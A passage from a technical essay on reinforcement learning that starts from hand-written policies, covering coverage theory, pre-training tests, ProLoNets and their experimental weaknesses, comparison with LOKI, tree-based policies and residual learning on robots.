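Perception is a separate problem, and most of these experiments don't test it. The wildfire drones receive distances, the BabyAI agent receives a list of what is in each cell, and on the real humanoid a motion-capture system measures where everything is. ARCHITECT does process raw observations, but with existing models and engineered components. A policy with rules about "the button" still needs a trained vision model to find the button in the camera image.

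People also leave out things they could easily say. The hints about the box and the special cells each took a sentence or two, but someone had to see the policy fail first. Silva and Gombolay asked their participants for rules only once. Showing people the result and asking again would probably recover some of what they left out, though not the 0.22.

For the rest, it helps to choose the right level of description. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, notes that the success of coding agents depends on how abstract their interface is. HuGo works because the rules specify where the hand should go and a trained controller moves it there. In *InterPReT* (2026), laypeople's instructions determine the program's structure, and training on their demonstrations sets its numerical values, even for fast continuous control.

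Words can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent state what each skill should depend on, and built these statements into policy training. For example, a grasp depends only on where the gripper is relative to the object. With two demonstrations per task, the policies succeeded in 89.6% of attempts in situations unlike the demonstrations, compared with 37.9% when every skill used the same fixed assumption. The movement still came from the demonstrations, so someone had to be able to perform it.

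If nobody can specify the policy, the learner has to practise. *Embodied First Exam* describes ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents train a policy on a real robot instead of writing the movements as code. The agents reached 99% success on delicate tasks such as organising a box of pins. The system resets the scene and checks the outcome after each attempt, so someone must still be able to describe a well-organised box.

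## Testing a written policy before training

A written policy is usually right in some situations and wrong in others. Reinforcement learning can correct the mistakes only if the policy sometimes earns a reward. The policy's author can measure how often that happens before training begins.

### A task with one rewarded sequence

Take a task with 20 steps and four actions per step, where one sequence of actions earns a point and every other sequence earns nothing. Random play picks the right action a quarter of the time, so it completes the sequence with probability 0.25²⁰, or about once in a trillion episodes. Better policies succeed far more often:

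| Chance of the right action at each step | Episodes per success | Successes in 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (random play) | 1.1 trillion | 0.0000001 |
| 50% | 1.05 million | 0.1 |
| 60% | 27,000 | 4 |
| 70% | 1,250 | 80 |
| 90% | 8 | 12,000 |

Going from 60% to 70% gives the learner about 20 times as many successes to learn from. An afternoon spent improving the rules can therefore help more than much more training.

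These figures apply to a policy that picks its actions partly at random, with the same chance of being right at every step. Most written rules are deterministic. A policy that always gets the same 18 steps right and the same two wrong is also right 90% of the time, but it never succeeds unless the learner adds some randomness. If the rules are wrong at one step, replacing about one action in 15 with a random one gives a success about every 160 episodes. If they are wrong at two steps, the best mix of rule-based and random actions gives a success about every 6,000 episodes.

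How often the environment gives a reward matters as much as the rules. If it confirmed each correct action, a learner that kept the correct ones would need about four random tries per step, or 80 in total. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar contrast for a simplified language model that writes N symbols, each chosen from k options. In the worst case, the number of reward queries grows with kᴺ if only the finished answer earns a reward, and with N·k if every correct symbol does.

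### Why the score is not enough

A policy's average return doesn't show how much it can learn from practice. The performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, helps explain why. Let V(s) be the return that the old policy expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the return if the learner takes action a first and then follows the old policy. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the old policy does on average. The lemma says that the difference in return between a new policy and the old one equals the old policy's advantages, added up along an episode that the new policy plays:

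J(π′) − J(π) = E[Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ)], with states and actions from π′.

Kakade and Langford state the performance difference lemma for discounted rewards, and *Beyond No Regret* (2021) gives the version for a fixed number of steps. The proof uses the fact that each advantage equals, on average, the reward at that step plus V of the next state minus V of the current one. Summing the advantages cancels every V term except the first, which is the old policy's return.

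In the 20-step task, suppose the old policy is the one that is right 70% of the time and the new one is perfect. At the last step, the right action has an advantage of 0.3, because it turns a 70% chance of success into certainty. At the first step, its advantage is only 0.0003, because the old policy still has to get the other 19 actions right. The perfect policy stays on the correct path, so its advantages add up to 0.999, the whole difference in return between the two policies.

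But the old policy reaches the last step on the correct path only once in about 880 episodes. Weighted by how often the old policy visits each state, the same advantages add up to 0.007. A learner that trains on its own visits therefore gets very little evidence that changing is worthwhile, even though it could gain almost a full point. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives an example in which the starting model picks the right step too rarely for that step to have a clear advantage in the final reward, so training settles on a poor solution.

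A policy with a higher score can even be a worse starting point for training. Suppose one of the wrong actions at the first step gave 0.1 points and ended the episode. A policy that always took that action would score about 125 times as much as the 70% policy, but it would never reach the second step.

### Coverage

Kakade and Langford bound the gap between a policy and the best one by two factors multiplied together. One is the largest improvement still available in the states the policy visits, and the other is the mismatch between its visits and those of the best policy. Later work calls this match coverage. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, measure it by the ratio

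C* = max d*(s, a) / d_μ(s, a),

where d* is how often the best policy takes action a in state s at a given step, d_μ is how often the starting policy does, and the maximum is over all steps, states and actions. A ratio of 1 is perfect. In the 20-step task, C* is about 8 for the 90% policy, 1,250 for the 70% policy and 1.1 trillion for random play. For deterministic rules with a single mistake on the path, it is infinite.

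Xie and colleagues study a learner that can practise in the environment and also consult a reference policy. With S states, A actions and H steps, a learner that only collects data with the reference policy can come within ε of the best return after about H³SC*/ε² episodes, if ε is small. A learner that ignores the reference policy and explores systematically needs about H³SA/ε². The two differ only in whether they contain C* or A. Xie and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better than

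H³S · min(C*, A) / ε²,

up to constants and logarithms. A reference policy with C* above the number of actions therefore doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, and combining it cleverly with exploration doesn't help either. In the proof, the reference policy picks at random from a shortlist that includes the best action, so the learner can skip the other actions but still has to test the whole shortlist. Rules that narrowed StarCraft's 44 actions to five would cut the work to about a ninth.

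With four actions, the starting policy in the 20-step task would need to be right more than 93% of the time to bring C* below 4. This is a high bar for written rules, but it assumes a comparison with a learner that explores very well. If the learner can see whether it is still on the correct path, it can try the actions in turn, keep those that stay on the path, and finish within 61 episodes. According to *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), practical deep reinforcement learning often explores at random instead. Without the 70% policy, such a learner would need closer to a trillion episodes than 61.

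Rules that are good only for the early steps can still help. Xie and colleagues analyse a reference policy that covers the best policy up to some step and may be useless afterwards. Their algorithm follows the reference policy up to that step, explores systematically from there, and then learns the early steps from the reference policy's data. If C* is 2 for the first 16 of the 20 steps, their bound is less than half the bound for exploring from scratch, ignoring constants. Acting at random for the last four steps, rather than exploring systematically, would multiply C* by 256.

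### What recent work adds

Coverage affects computing time as well as data. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a language model can learn from a modest number of rewards despite poor coverage, if the training method deliberately seeks out informative responses. However, the number of responses the model must generate still grows with the coverage ratio, up to a limit set by how far training may move from the starting model. For methods that sample without seeking out informative responses, the number of rewards needed grows too.

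Imitation can produce a policy that scores as well as possible but never takes an action it needs for further improvement. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* for cloning from a small set of demonstrations. If the expert rarely takes an action, the demonstrations may not include it. The clone then gives that action zero probability, so it never tries the action in practice and can't learn its value. They instead spread the policy's choices more widely in states with few demonstrations, which improved later reinforcement learning on simulated and real robots. Someone writing rules by hand could do something similar by keeping the rules they trust nearly deterministic and adding more randomness where they are guessing.

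Two studies of language models support testing for rare successes as well as the average. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a graph-reasoning task, a model's coverage could get worse during training while its average fit to the data kept improving. Coverage better predicted whether at least one of many attempts would succeed. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that a model's score before reinforcement learning on mathematics was often a misleading guide to the final result. Success within many attempts and the loss on unseen examples were both better predictors.

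*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes reinforcement learning needs, using small language models in a puzzle world. A key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed twice, the agent should try a hammer. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

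Before training, they calculated how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched to the hammer and won. About one run in ten learned to switch when 10 such groups were expected, compared with half when 35 were expected and nine in ten when 80 were. Most runs learned to switch on all nine test rules or on none. When switching was very rare, training made it even rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

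By this standard, 100,000 episodes of the 20-step task in small groups would probably be enough for the 70% policy and too few for the 60% one. The thresholds come from one puzzle, and changing the training recipe raised them up to threefold. Under all twelve changes, though, the count still predicted success better than the number of problems or attempts did.

### Tests to run first

A designer can test a written policy by running it with the same randomness it will have in training, for about a tenth of the planned number of training episodes, and counting how many earn any reward. If none of n episodes succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. No successes in 10,000 episodes would mean a rate below about 30 in 100,000, which gives less than even odds in the puzzle world.

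Small tests provide much weaker evidence. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes two programming tasks that a model failed in all 64 attempts. After training on its own reviews of failed attempts, it solved them 1.75% and 3.29% of the time. This suggests that a model can learn from failures if it gets more information from them than a score of zero, but a model that already succeeded 1.75% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing all 64 attempts.

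In cart-pole, every policy passes this test because every step earns a point. The useful check there is whether better attempts earn visibly more points than worse ones.

The starting states need to vary as well. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested five robot policies on ten tasks after moving the target 4 to 12 cm, outside its usual range. The success rate fell in 49 of the 50 policy-task combinations. In one task, moving the target 8 cm reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%.

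Calculating C* requires knowing the best policy, but people can often name states that any successful attempt must pass through, then count how many episodes reach each one. Suppose that in 10,000 episodes a robot reaches the shelf 9,000 times, grasps the bottle 6,000 times and lifts it 12 times. Most episodes fail between grasping and lifting, and C* is at least 10,000/12, or about 830, if the best policy always succeeds. If no episode reaches a state, the designer can revise the rules or add randomness at the step leading to it.

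Random play from the same starting states gives a baseline for both counts. Rules that reach fewer of the necessary states than random play are a poor starting point, even if they score higher. Sometimes random play is nearly enough. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes a simple planner that tries short sequences of actions, follows each with random play, and keeps the actions with the best average result. In more than half of the benchmark's environments, the planner found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. If the planner works on the task at hand, written rules will help little. In other tasks, random play is far too slow. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. Random play needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, while a rule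 that always picks the third action needs about 50.

Finding the rule that fails most requires a record of which rule chose each action. Counting how often each rule appears in failed episodes is misleading, because common rules appear in nearly all of them. A better test is to return the simulator to a state where the rule applied, try each of the other actions for one step, and let the written policy finish the episode. If another action gets a higher average score, the rule is wrong in that state. Multiplying the gain by how often the policy reaches such states shows which correction would raise the current score most, but a rule that applies just before an unvisited state may matter more for learning.

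In the 20-step task, 60 such trials are enough to find a single mistake. With two mistakes, any one change alone earns zero reward, and checking all pairs takes up to 1,710 trials. The necessary states help here too, because a change that gets the policy further is useful even if it earns no reward.

### When to go back to demonstrations

A low score alone is no reason to abandon a written policy. If the policy reaches every necessary state and occasionally succeeds, it is ready for training. If successes are rare, a longer training run may be enough. In the puzzle world, 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the original training budget learned a switch that no run had learned before. Continuing a run worked better than restarting it, because each restart discarded earlier progress.

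If the starting policy never succeeds, switching algorithms may not help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a language model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at the start, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four reinforcement learning methods tested, including ones designed to reward progress or encourage variety. On a small graph, where the model began with about 20% success, it learned with all four methods.

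Mixing in graphs with five branches of five nodes let ordinary reinforcement learning solve the large graphs. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help, because the model could solve them without learning to search. To help, an easier version of a task therefore has to require the same skill as the harder version.

Demonstrations become the better choice when the policy gets no reward in a large test, never reaches some necessary state even with added randomness, and its author cannot say what to do there. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a general-purpose robot model that skipped the initial training on demonstrations of a pick-and-place task still had near-zero success in simulation after several million steps of reinforcement learning, even though that training included an imitation term. Before recording demonstrations, someone should complete the task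 once by hand to check that the environment gives the reward, since a broken reward would also produce a score of zero. If the policy already handles the rest of the task, the demonstrations can focus on the part where it gets stuck.

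## Turning written rules into a trainable network

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by making many small changes to its parameters. A rule such as "if the cart is right of centre, push left" is hard to adjust this way because it either applies or it doesn't. Silva and Gombolay solve this with ProLoNets (Propositional Logic Nets), which are neural networks built from a person's decision tree. The network starts with the preferences in the rules, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then adjust it.

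### From rules to weights

Each check in the tree becomes a node with a threshold c and a list of weights w, one for every number in the state x. The node computes

D = σ(α(w · x − c)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. D measures how true the check is, and α controls how sharply D changes around the threshold.

Each action at the end of a branch becomes a leaf, a list with a 1 for that action and a 0 for all the others. The network calculates the probability of the path to each leaf by multiplying the node outputs along it, using D for each "yes" and 1 − D for each "no". These path probabilities add up to 1. The network then multiplies each leaf by its path probability and adds up the results.

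Silva and Gombolay's example is the cart-pole rule "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right". The check looks only at the cart's position, so w = [1, 0, 0, 0] and c = 0. The leaves are [1, 0] for left and [0, 1] for right. In the state [2, 1, 0, 3], the cart is two units right of centre, so with α = 1 the check gives σ(2) = 0.88. The output is

0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12],

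which Silva and Gombolay read as an 88% chance of pushing left.

Training can change the weights, thresholds, leaves and α. For example, if it raises the weight on the pole's angle, a check that began as "is the cart right of centre?" also comes to depend on that angle. Silva and Gombolay found that a network with only one check and two leaves still learned cart-pole very quickly, probably because a weighted sum of all four numbers is enough to balance the pole.

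### How closely the network follows its rules

The example leaves out the softmax at the end of the network Silva and Gombolay describe. The softmax raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by their sum, which turns [0.88, 0.12] into [0.68, 0.32]. In an early public version of the code, Silva includes the softmax and sets the leaves to 1 and 0, so that network would push left 68% of the time.

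When the leaves are set to 1 and 0, the softmax limits how often the starting network can take the action its rules recommend, even when every check is certain. The limit is 73% with two actions, 48% with four and 6% with 44. For the StarCraft tasks, the code picks only among the three most probable actions, which raises the limit to 58%. Training can raise these limits by increasing the leaf values. A designer who wants the network to follow its rules 90% of the time from the start could replace the 1s with about 2.2 for two actions, or about 6 for 44 actions.

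The sharpness α also matters. At α = 0 every check returns 50% regardless of the state, and at high values the checks become almost strict yes-or-no rules. Silva and Gombolay start with α = 1 in every task, but its effect depends on the units of the state. In the wildfire study, where distances can reach the hundreds, a check on a fire's direction is nearly always close to 0 or 1. In cart-pole, the pole's angle is in radians and an episode ends at 0.21, so the check "is the pole leaning left?" never gets above about 55%.

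The starting network for cart-pole therefore plays almost at random. The rules in Silva's code correctly push the cart towards the pole's lean. But when the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is stationary at the 12-degree tilt limit, the network built from the full tree pushes that way 51% of the time if the pole leans left and 53% if it leans right. Sharper checks would not make this a good policy, because near the centre the rules do not depend on how fast the pole is falling.

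The StarCraft tree has the same problem. One of its checks tests whether the player has a gateway, a building that trains soldiers. With a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, building the first gateway only raises the check's output from 38% to 62%. For another building, the code uses a weight of 10, which raises the output from 38% to almost 100%. With the same weight and a threshold of 5, the output would rise from under 1% to over 99%. A correct set of rules can still produce a network that hardly follows them, so anyone using this method should calculate the network's action probabilities in a few typical states before training.

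### Adding rules during training

A tree with few checks can make only a few distinctions, however long it trains. ProLoNets therefore keep a second, deeper copy of the network in which a random new check and two random new leaves replace each leaf. The original network selects the actions, and both networks train on the results after each episode. The program then determines for each leaf whether to move the new check into the original network.

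The decision depends on entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when a leaf always picks the same action and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. The original network grows at a leaf if

H(old leaf) > H(new leaf 1) + H(new leaf 2) + ε,

where ε is a safety margin. In Silva and Gombolay's example, the old leaf is [0.5, 0.5] and the new ones are [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. The two sides are 0.69 and 0.65 without the margin, so the network would grow. But their experiments use a margin of 0.1, which makes the right side 0.75, so it would not. Each new leaf would have to favour one action by about 91%.

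This test measures how decisive the leaves are, not how much reward they earn. Two new leaves that both choose left 99% of the time would pass, even though the new check would make no difference. A leaf that picks one action more than about 98% of the time can never grow, because its entropy is below the margin. So if a person's rule is wrong in some situations and the network has become confident in it, growth cannot add the missing exception.

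### What the rules contributed

Silva and Gombolay tested ProLoNets on four tasks, using rules that one of them wrote. The tasks were cart-pole; lunar lander, where a small ship has to land gently; the StarCraft II minigame with marines and zerglings; and a simplified version of the full StarCraft II game. The minigame gives a point for each enemy killed and takes one away for each marine lost.

The table shows the rewards for the first three tasks, in thousands. These must be totals over a whole training run, since the maximum reward for a cart-pole episode is 500.

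| Starting network | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with growth | 449 ± 15 | 86 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Rules, no growth | 415 ± 27 | 49 ± 20 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |
| Random weights | 401 ± 26 | 55 ± 19 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Rules, 5% negated | 426 ± 30 | 50 ± 22 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| Rules, 10% negated | 369 ± 28 | 45 ± 22 | 5.9 ± 1.2 |
| Rules, 15% negated | 424 ± 29 | 45 ± 22 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |

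In Silva's code the random network does not grow, so the fairest comparison is with the rule-based network that does not grow either. In that comparison, the rules made no clear difference in cart-pole (415 against 401) or lunar lander (49 against 55). This is unsurprising for cart-pole, where the rules barely affect the starting behaviour and random networks of every size tested also solved the task. Growth seems to have helped in lunar lander, but the spread of ±33 is wide.

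The Zerglings result is much stronger, and it is the best evidence in the study that the content of the rules matters. Two networks of the same design were trained in the same way, and the only intended difference was whether they started with rules or random weights. The network that started with rules scored 8.8, while the random one scored −1.3 and lost more marines than it killed zerglings.

The last three rows show the effect of mistakes in the rules. Silva and Gombolay negated each set of weights, each threshold and each leaf with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%. In the Zerglings task, this reduced the reward by between a third and a half, but even the worst of these networks did far better than the random one. The drop in reward did not grow steadily with the number of mistakes, which suggests that the results are quite noisy.

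Silva and Gombolay take the small performance losses in cart-pole and lunar lander as a sign that the method tolerates poor rules. Another explanation is that good rules were not helping there either, so making them worse did little harm. Many of the negations also had no effect, because nine of the eleven thresholds in the cart-pole code are zero. At the 5% setting, the "mistaken" cart-pole network has more than a one-in-four chance of containing no mistake.

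Negating numbers also imitates human error poorly. Negating the threshold in "is the marine more than 3.5 units east of its ally?" gives "is it less than 3.5 units west, or anywhere to the east?", which a person is unlikely to write. People more often forget a situation or choose the wrong threshold.

### The full game of StarCraft II

In the full game, the agent has to gather resources, construct buildings, train an army and destroy the opponent. Silva and Gombolay's rules cover a basic build order and say when to attack. The agent first trained against the easiest built-in opponent and moved up a level whenever it won more than 80% of its games.

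| Opponent | Rules before training | After training | All other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

The rules won about one game in seven against the easiest opponent, so the learner had wins to learn from at the start. At that rate, the network would win about 700 of 5,000 games even without training. None of the other agents, including two standard neural networks and a ProLoNet with random weights, won a game in 5,000 attempts.

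Some features of the set-up favoured an agent that could already win. After each update, Silva and Gombolay checked whether the agent's chance of winning had gone down, and undid the update if it had. This check doesn't help an agent that always loses. Silva's code also restricts each choice to the three most probable actions, which probably mattered too. In a network that starts with rules, those three are likely to be actions that the rules recommend in similar situations, but in a random network with 44 actions they are arbitrary, and the other 41 get no trials in a given state until training changes the ranking.

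The experiment also used a much simpler version of the game. The state is a list of 193 numbers, mostly counts of units and buildings, and the agent picks from the 44 general commands without choosing where to click. These simplifications helped every agent, but they made it possible to write a useful strategy in about ten checks. The experiment doesn't show whether rules would help as much in the ordinary game, with its images and thousands of possible actions.

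Silva and Gombolay average over only five runs in the first three tasks and give no spread for the full game. In Silva's code, all five runs of cart-pole and lunar lander reset the random number generators to the same seed, so the "random" networks all start from identical weights. CORE Robotics Lab's *ProLoNets*, the code released with the published study, can use pre-specified seeds instead, so the published figures may not have this problem.

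The comparison also leaves out the effort of writing the rules. For the Zerglings task, the researchers tried trees with 6 to 15 checks and kept the best one. In lunar lander, they noticed that agents kept firing their side engines after landing, so they added checks for whether both legs were on the ground. Developing rules this way is sensible, but someone with only one attempt would probably start from a worse policy.

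### The comparison with LOKI

Silva and Gombolay present ProLoNets as an alternative to imitation learning. Their main evidence is a comparison with LOKI, which imitates a teacher before it switches to reinforcement learning. In their experiment, that teacher was a program with their own rules, so the experiment only compares using rules as a teacher with using them as a starting point. We can't tell from it whether rules are better than demonstrations from a person.

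Cheng and colleagues, who developed LOKI, give good reason to expect that imitating a teacher for a while and then switching to reinforcement learning will work about as well as starting reinforcement learning from the teacher itself. They prove that it is almost as good if the learner's network can represent the teacher well. In their experiments on five simulated control tasks, averaged over 25 random seeds, LOKI caught up with a learner that started from the teacher. They call that learner "ideal" because people normally can't copy a teacher directly into the learner's network. ProLoNets make this possible when the teacher is a set of rules.

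The two methods did not perform equally in Silva and Gombolay's experiments. On the Zerglings task, LOKI learned to play about as well as its teacher but did not improve further. In the full game it never won, even after 1,000 episodes of imitation and thousands more of reinforcement learning. An accurate copy of rules that win 14% of games should also win about 14%, so LOKI's lack of wins suggests that the imitation stage failed, either because the learner did not copy its teacher or because the teacher was worse than the ProLoNet's starting rules.

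There is some evidence for both. LOKI used an ordinary seven-layer network, and Silva and Gombolay report finding no version of it that succeeded in either StarCraft task. Silva's code also applies the softmax twice in the imitation loss. With 44 actions, this initially shrinks the learning signal to about 1/44 of its normal size, although the optimiser rescales its steps and may make up for much of that.

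The teacher's rules also differ somewhat from the ProLoNet's in that code. The teacher trains void rays, a type of warship, only once it has two stargates, the buildings that produce them, while the ProLoNet's rules require only one. In lunar lander, one of the teacher's checks is whether the vertical speed is below 0.2, but the matching check in the network uses −0.2, so a ship that is sinking slowly passes only the teacher's check. Silva and Gombolay describe the rules as the same, so they may have corrected these differences before the final experiments.

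Silva and Gombolay also used a fixed imitation stage, unlike the original LOKI, and tuned its length for each task, from 200 episodes in cart-pole to 1,000 in the full game. Cheng and colleagues draw the length at random, with longer stages more likely, and their guarantee depends on this. The difference probably mattered less than the problems with the network and the teacher.

A better test would use the tree-shaped network for both methods. One copy would start with the rules in its weights, and the other would start with random weights and learn the same rules by imitation. If both then improved equally well, the advantage would come from the network design. The released code can't run this test because its imitation option works only with the ordinary network.

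ProLoNets are still a reasonable choice in practice, because writing the rules into the weights takes no training and cannot fail in the way that imitation apparently did here. But this study does not show that imitation will fail for someone who already has an ordinary network that learns well and a program that can label states.

Silva and Gombolay also compared ProLoNets with deep jointly-informed neural networks (DJINN), which Humbird, Peterson and McClarren introduced in 2018. DJINN normally learns a decision tree from labelled data, then uses the tree's shape to set the number of units in a network and their connections. Silva and Gombolay adapted it to accept their hand-written tree. DJINN copies the tree's structure but not its rules, so it has to learn every threshold from scratch. It won no games either. Like the Zerglings result, this indicates that the structure is of little use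 in these tasks without the rules.

### Earlier and later work

Writing rules into a neural network is a much older idea than ProLoNets. In *Knowledge-based artificial neural networks* (1994), Towell and Shavlik turned logical rules into the weights of a network and then trained it on examples. Maclin and Shavlik applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *Creating advice-taking reinforcement learners* (1996), where a person watching the learner could give it instructions that became part of its network. Later experience could then refine or override them. ProLoNets mainly add the decision tree as the form of the rules, modern policy-gradient training and the growth step.

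Many researchers who have recently worked on trees in reinforcement learning want instead a policy that people can read after training, whether or not a person wrote the first version. ProLoNets are not ideal for this because the person who wrote the rules may no longer recognise them. A check that begins with the weights [1, 0, 0, 0] can end with four different non-zero weights, and every leaf has some influence in every state.

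*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) explains that converting such a "soft" tree into ordinary yes-or-no rules makes it easier to read, but the converted tree is no longer the policy that training optimised, and it can perform much worse. The same can happen when a tree copies a trained neural network. VIPER, a well-known method of this kind, limits the loss by using trees with about 1,000 nodes, which are too large for a person to follow.

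Their own method, SYMPOL, trains a yes-or-no tree directly. Each check uses only the input with the largest weight, and the program rounds the sigmoid to 0 or 1. In the cart-pole example, 0.88 would become 1, and only the "left" leaf would count. Rounding normally makes gradient-based training impossible, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output. SYMPOL avoids this problem by rounding when it chooses actions but ignoring the rounding when it calculates how to change the weights. The finished trees average about 50 nodes and perform about as well as ordinary neural networks in most of the test environments.

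Yes-or-no trees are harder to train because a change to the top check can send many states down a different branch. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on. They also extend the method to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which Silva and Gombolay left for future work. *Mitigating Information Loss* is about learning rules, but such a tree could presumably start from written ones. It would then apply its checks exactly, avoiding the units problem that weakens the rules in cart-pole. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that includes SYMPOL, shows that the approach works with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

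Other researchers simplify the policy after training. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) copies a neural network into a decision tree, then removes branches step by step so that a person can see how the large tree becomes the small one.

In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a soft tree learns when to repair parts of a bridge, and pruning reduces it to a single check with two possible outcomes. A transport agency can then add its own rule, such as requiring rehabilitation of a part once more than 10% of it is in CS4, the worst condition category. Because the rule is added after training, reinforcement learning cannot weaken it. This is useful for a legal requirement, but a rule that is only a rough guess is better added before training, so that training can correct it.

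## Using the written policy as a guide during training

ProLoNets accept rules only as a decision tree with a fixed list of actions. Many written policies take another form, such as a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. A designer can leave such a policy unchanged and call it while a separate network learns from a reward. These methods differ in how they combine the two policies and in whether the finished system still needs the written one.

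The evidence for these methods is uneven. Some experiments used policies learned from demonstrations, so only the experiments that used human-designed controllers can show that a project doesn't need demonstrations.

### Residual learning

In residual learning, the network learns a correction to the written policy's action:

a = a_base(s) + a_res(s).

If a controller steers at 0.30 and the network outputs −0.05, the car steers at 0.25. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the network on the reward that the combined action earns.

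The method needs actions that can be added, such as steering angles or motor forces. In cart-pole the only actions are pushing left and pushing right, so a small correction is impossible. The written policy also has to keep running after training, because the network has learned only the correction.

Designers often initialise the network's last layer to zero, so training begins with exactly the written policy's behaviour. When Iavorskaia and colleagues left out this step, their robot took 16 minutes instead of 8 to learn an easy peg insertion.

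Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) and Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea to robotics. The first group improved hand-designed and model-predictive controllers on long manipulation tasks, and the second corrected a conventional feedback controller on a real robot that assembled parts. Both groups started with controllers rather than policies cloned from demonstrations.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, applied the method to a 25-kilogram humanoid robot. Their base was a model-predictive controller, which uses a physical model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again, here 100 times a second. People had written the model, the objective and a fixed schedule for when each foot touches the ground. The motors received

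τ = τ_MPC + λ·τ_res,

with λ = 0.1. The small λ matters at the start of training. The network's outputs are target positions for the joints, so even an output of zero pulls the legs towards a default pose, and λ keeps this pull weak.

In simulation, the correction widened the range of forward speeds the robot could follow by roughly 78%, with gains of 12% for sideways movement and 9% for turning. The controller had no rule against the robot's knees colliding, and they collided in fast turns. After training with a penalty for these collisions, the robot raised its body and swung its legs differently, and its knees no longer touched.

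A network trained on the same rewards without the controller reached a similar range of speeds, but by tapping its feet rapidly and gliding across the floor. This gait probably exploits errors in the simulator and would be unlikely to work on a real robot. With the controller, the robot kept taking ordinary steps. This is good evidence that a written controller can make up for a reward that leaves out part of what its designers want, though Jeon and colleagues still had to write a reward with ten terms.

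The trained robot could also be easier to adjust. Doubling the controller's step height from 7.5 to 15 centimetres after training made the robot step higher and cross rougher ground without retraining. The real robot then walked forwards, sideways and in turns, in tests kept gentle to protect it.

The main drawback was computation time. A thousand rounds of training took three to four hours with the controller and about 30 minutes without it, because the program had to solve the planning problem for every simulated robot at every step. A policy written as a few if-then rules would add almost no computation time.

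A residual can be a large adjustment. Just before a foot landed, the learned forces almost completely opposed the controller's. The trained robot also put its heel and toe down separately, although the controller planned for them to land together.

### Limiting where the network makes corrections

A new network's corrections are close to random, so they can spoil actions that were already right. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the correction only where the base policy is unsure:

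a = a_base if u(s) < τ, and a_base + a_res otherwise.

Here u(s) is the base policy's uncertainty in state s, measured either by the distance from s to the nearest state in the training data or by how much the outputs of several copies of the policy differ. The threshold is τ = U·exp(−step/k), where U is its starting value and k sets how fast it falls. With k = 400,000, it halves about every 277,000 steps, so the network gradually gains control over more states. With a constant threshold, the learner didn't improve much on the base policy.

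The base policies came from demonstrations. In six simulated comparisons, including lifting a block and putting a square nut on a bolt, the method beat every alternative in five and matched the best in the sixth. It worked badly when the base policy was confidently wrong. In two versions of a kitchen task where the demonstrations included aimless play, the distance measure gave no improvement over the base policy, and disagreement between copies worked better.

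Neither measure applies directly to written rules, because a rule has no training data to be far from and copies of the same program always give the same output. However, the rules' author could mark the ones they are guessing at, or a designer could compare rules from several people and allow corrections where the rules conflict. Dodeja and colleagues did not test either option.

A deterministic base policy did have one practical advantage, which was that the critic worked as well when it evaluated the correction alone. If the base policy picks its actions partly at random, the critic has to evaluate the whole action, base plus correction, because the same correction can be good with one base action and bad with another.

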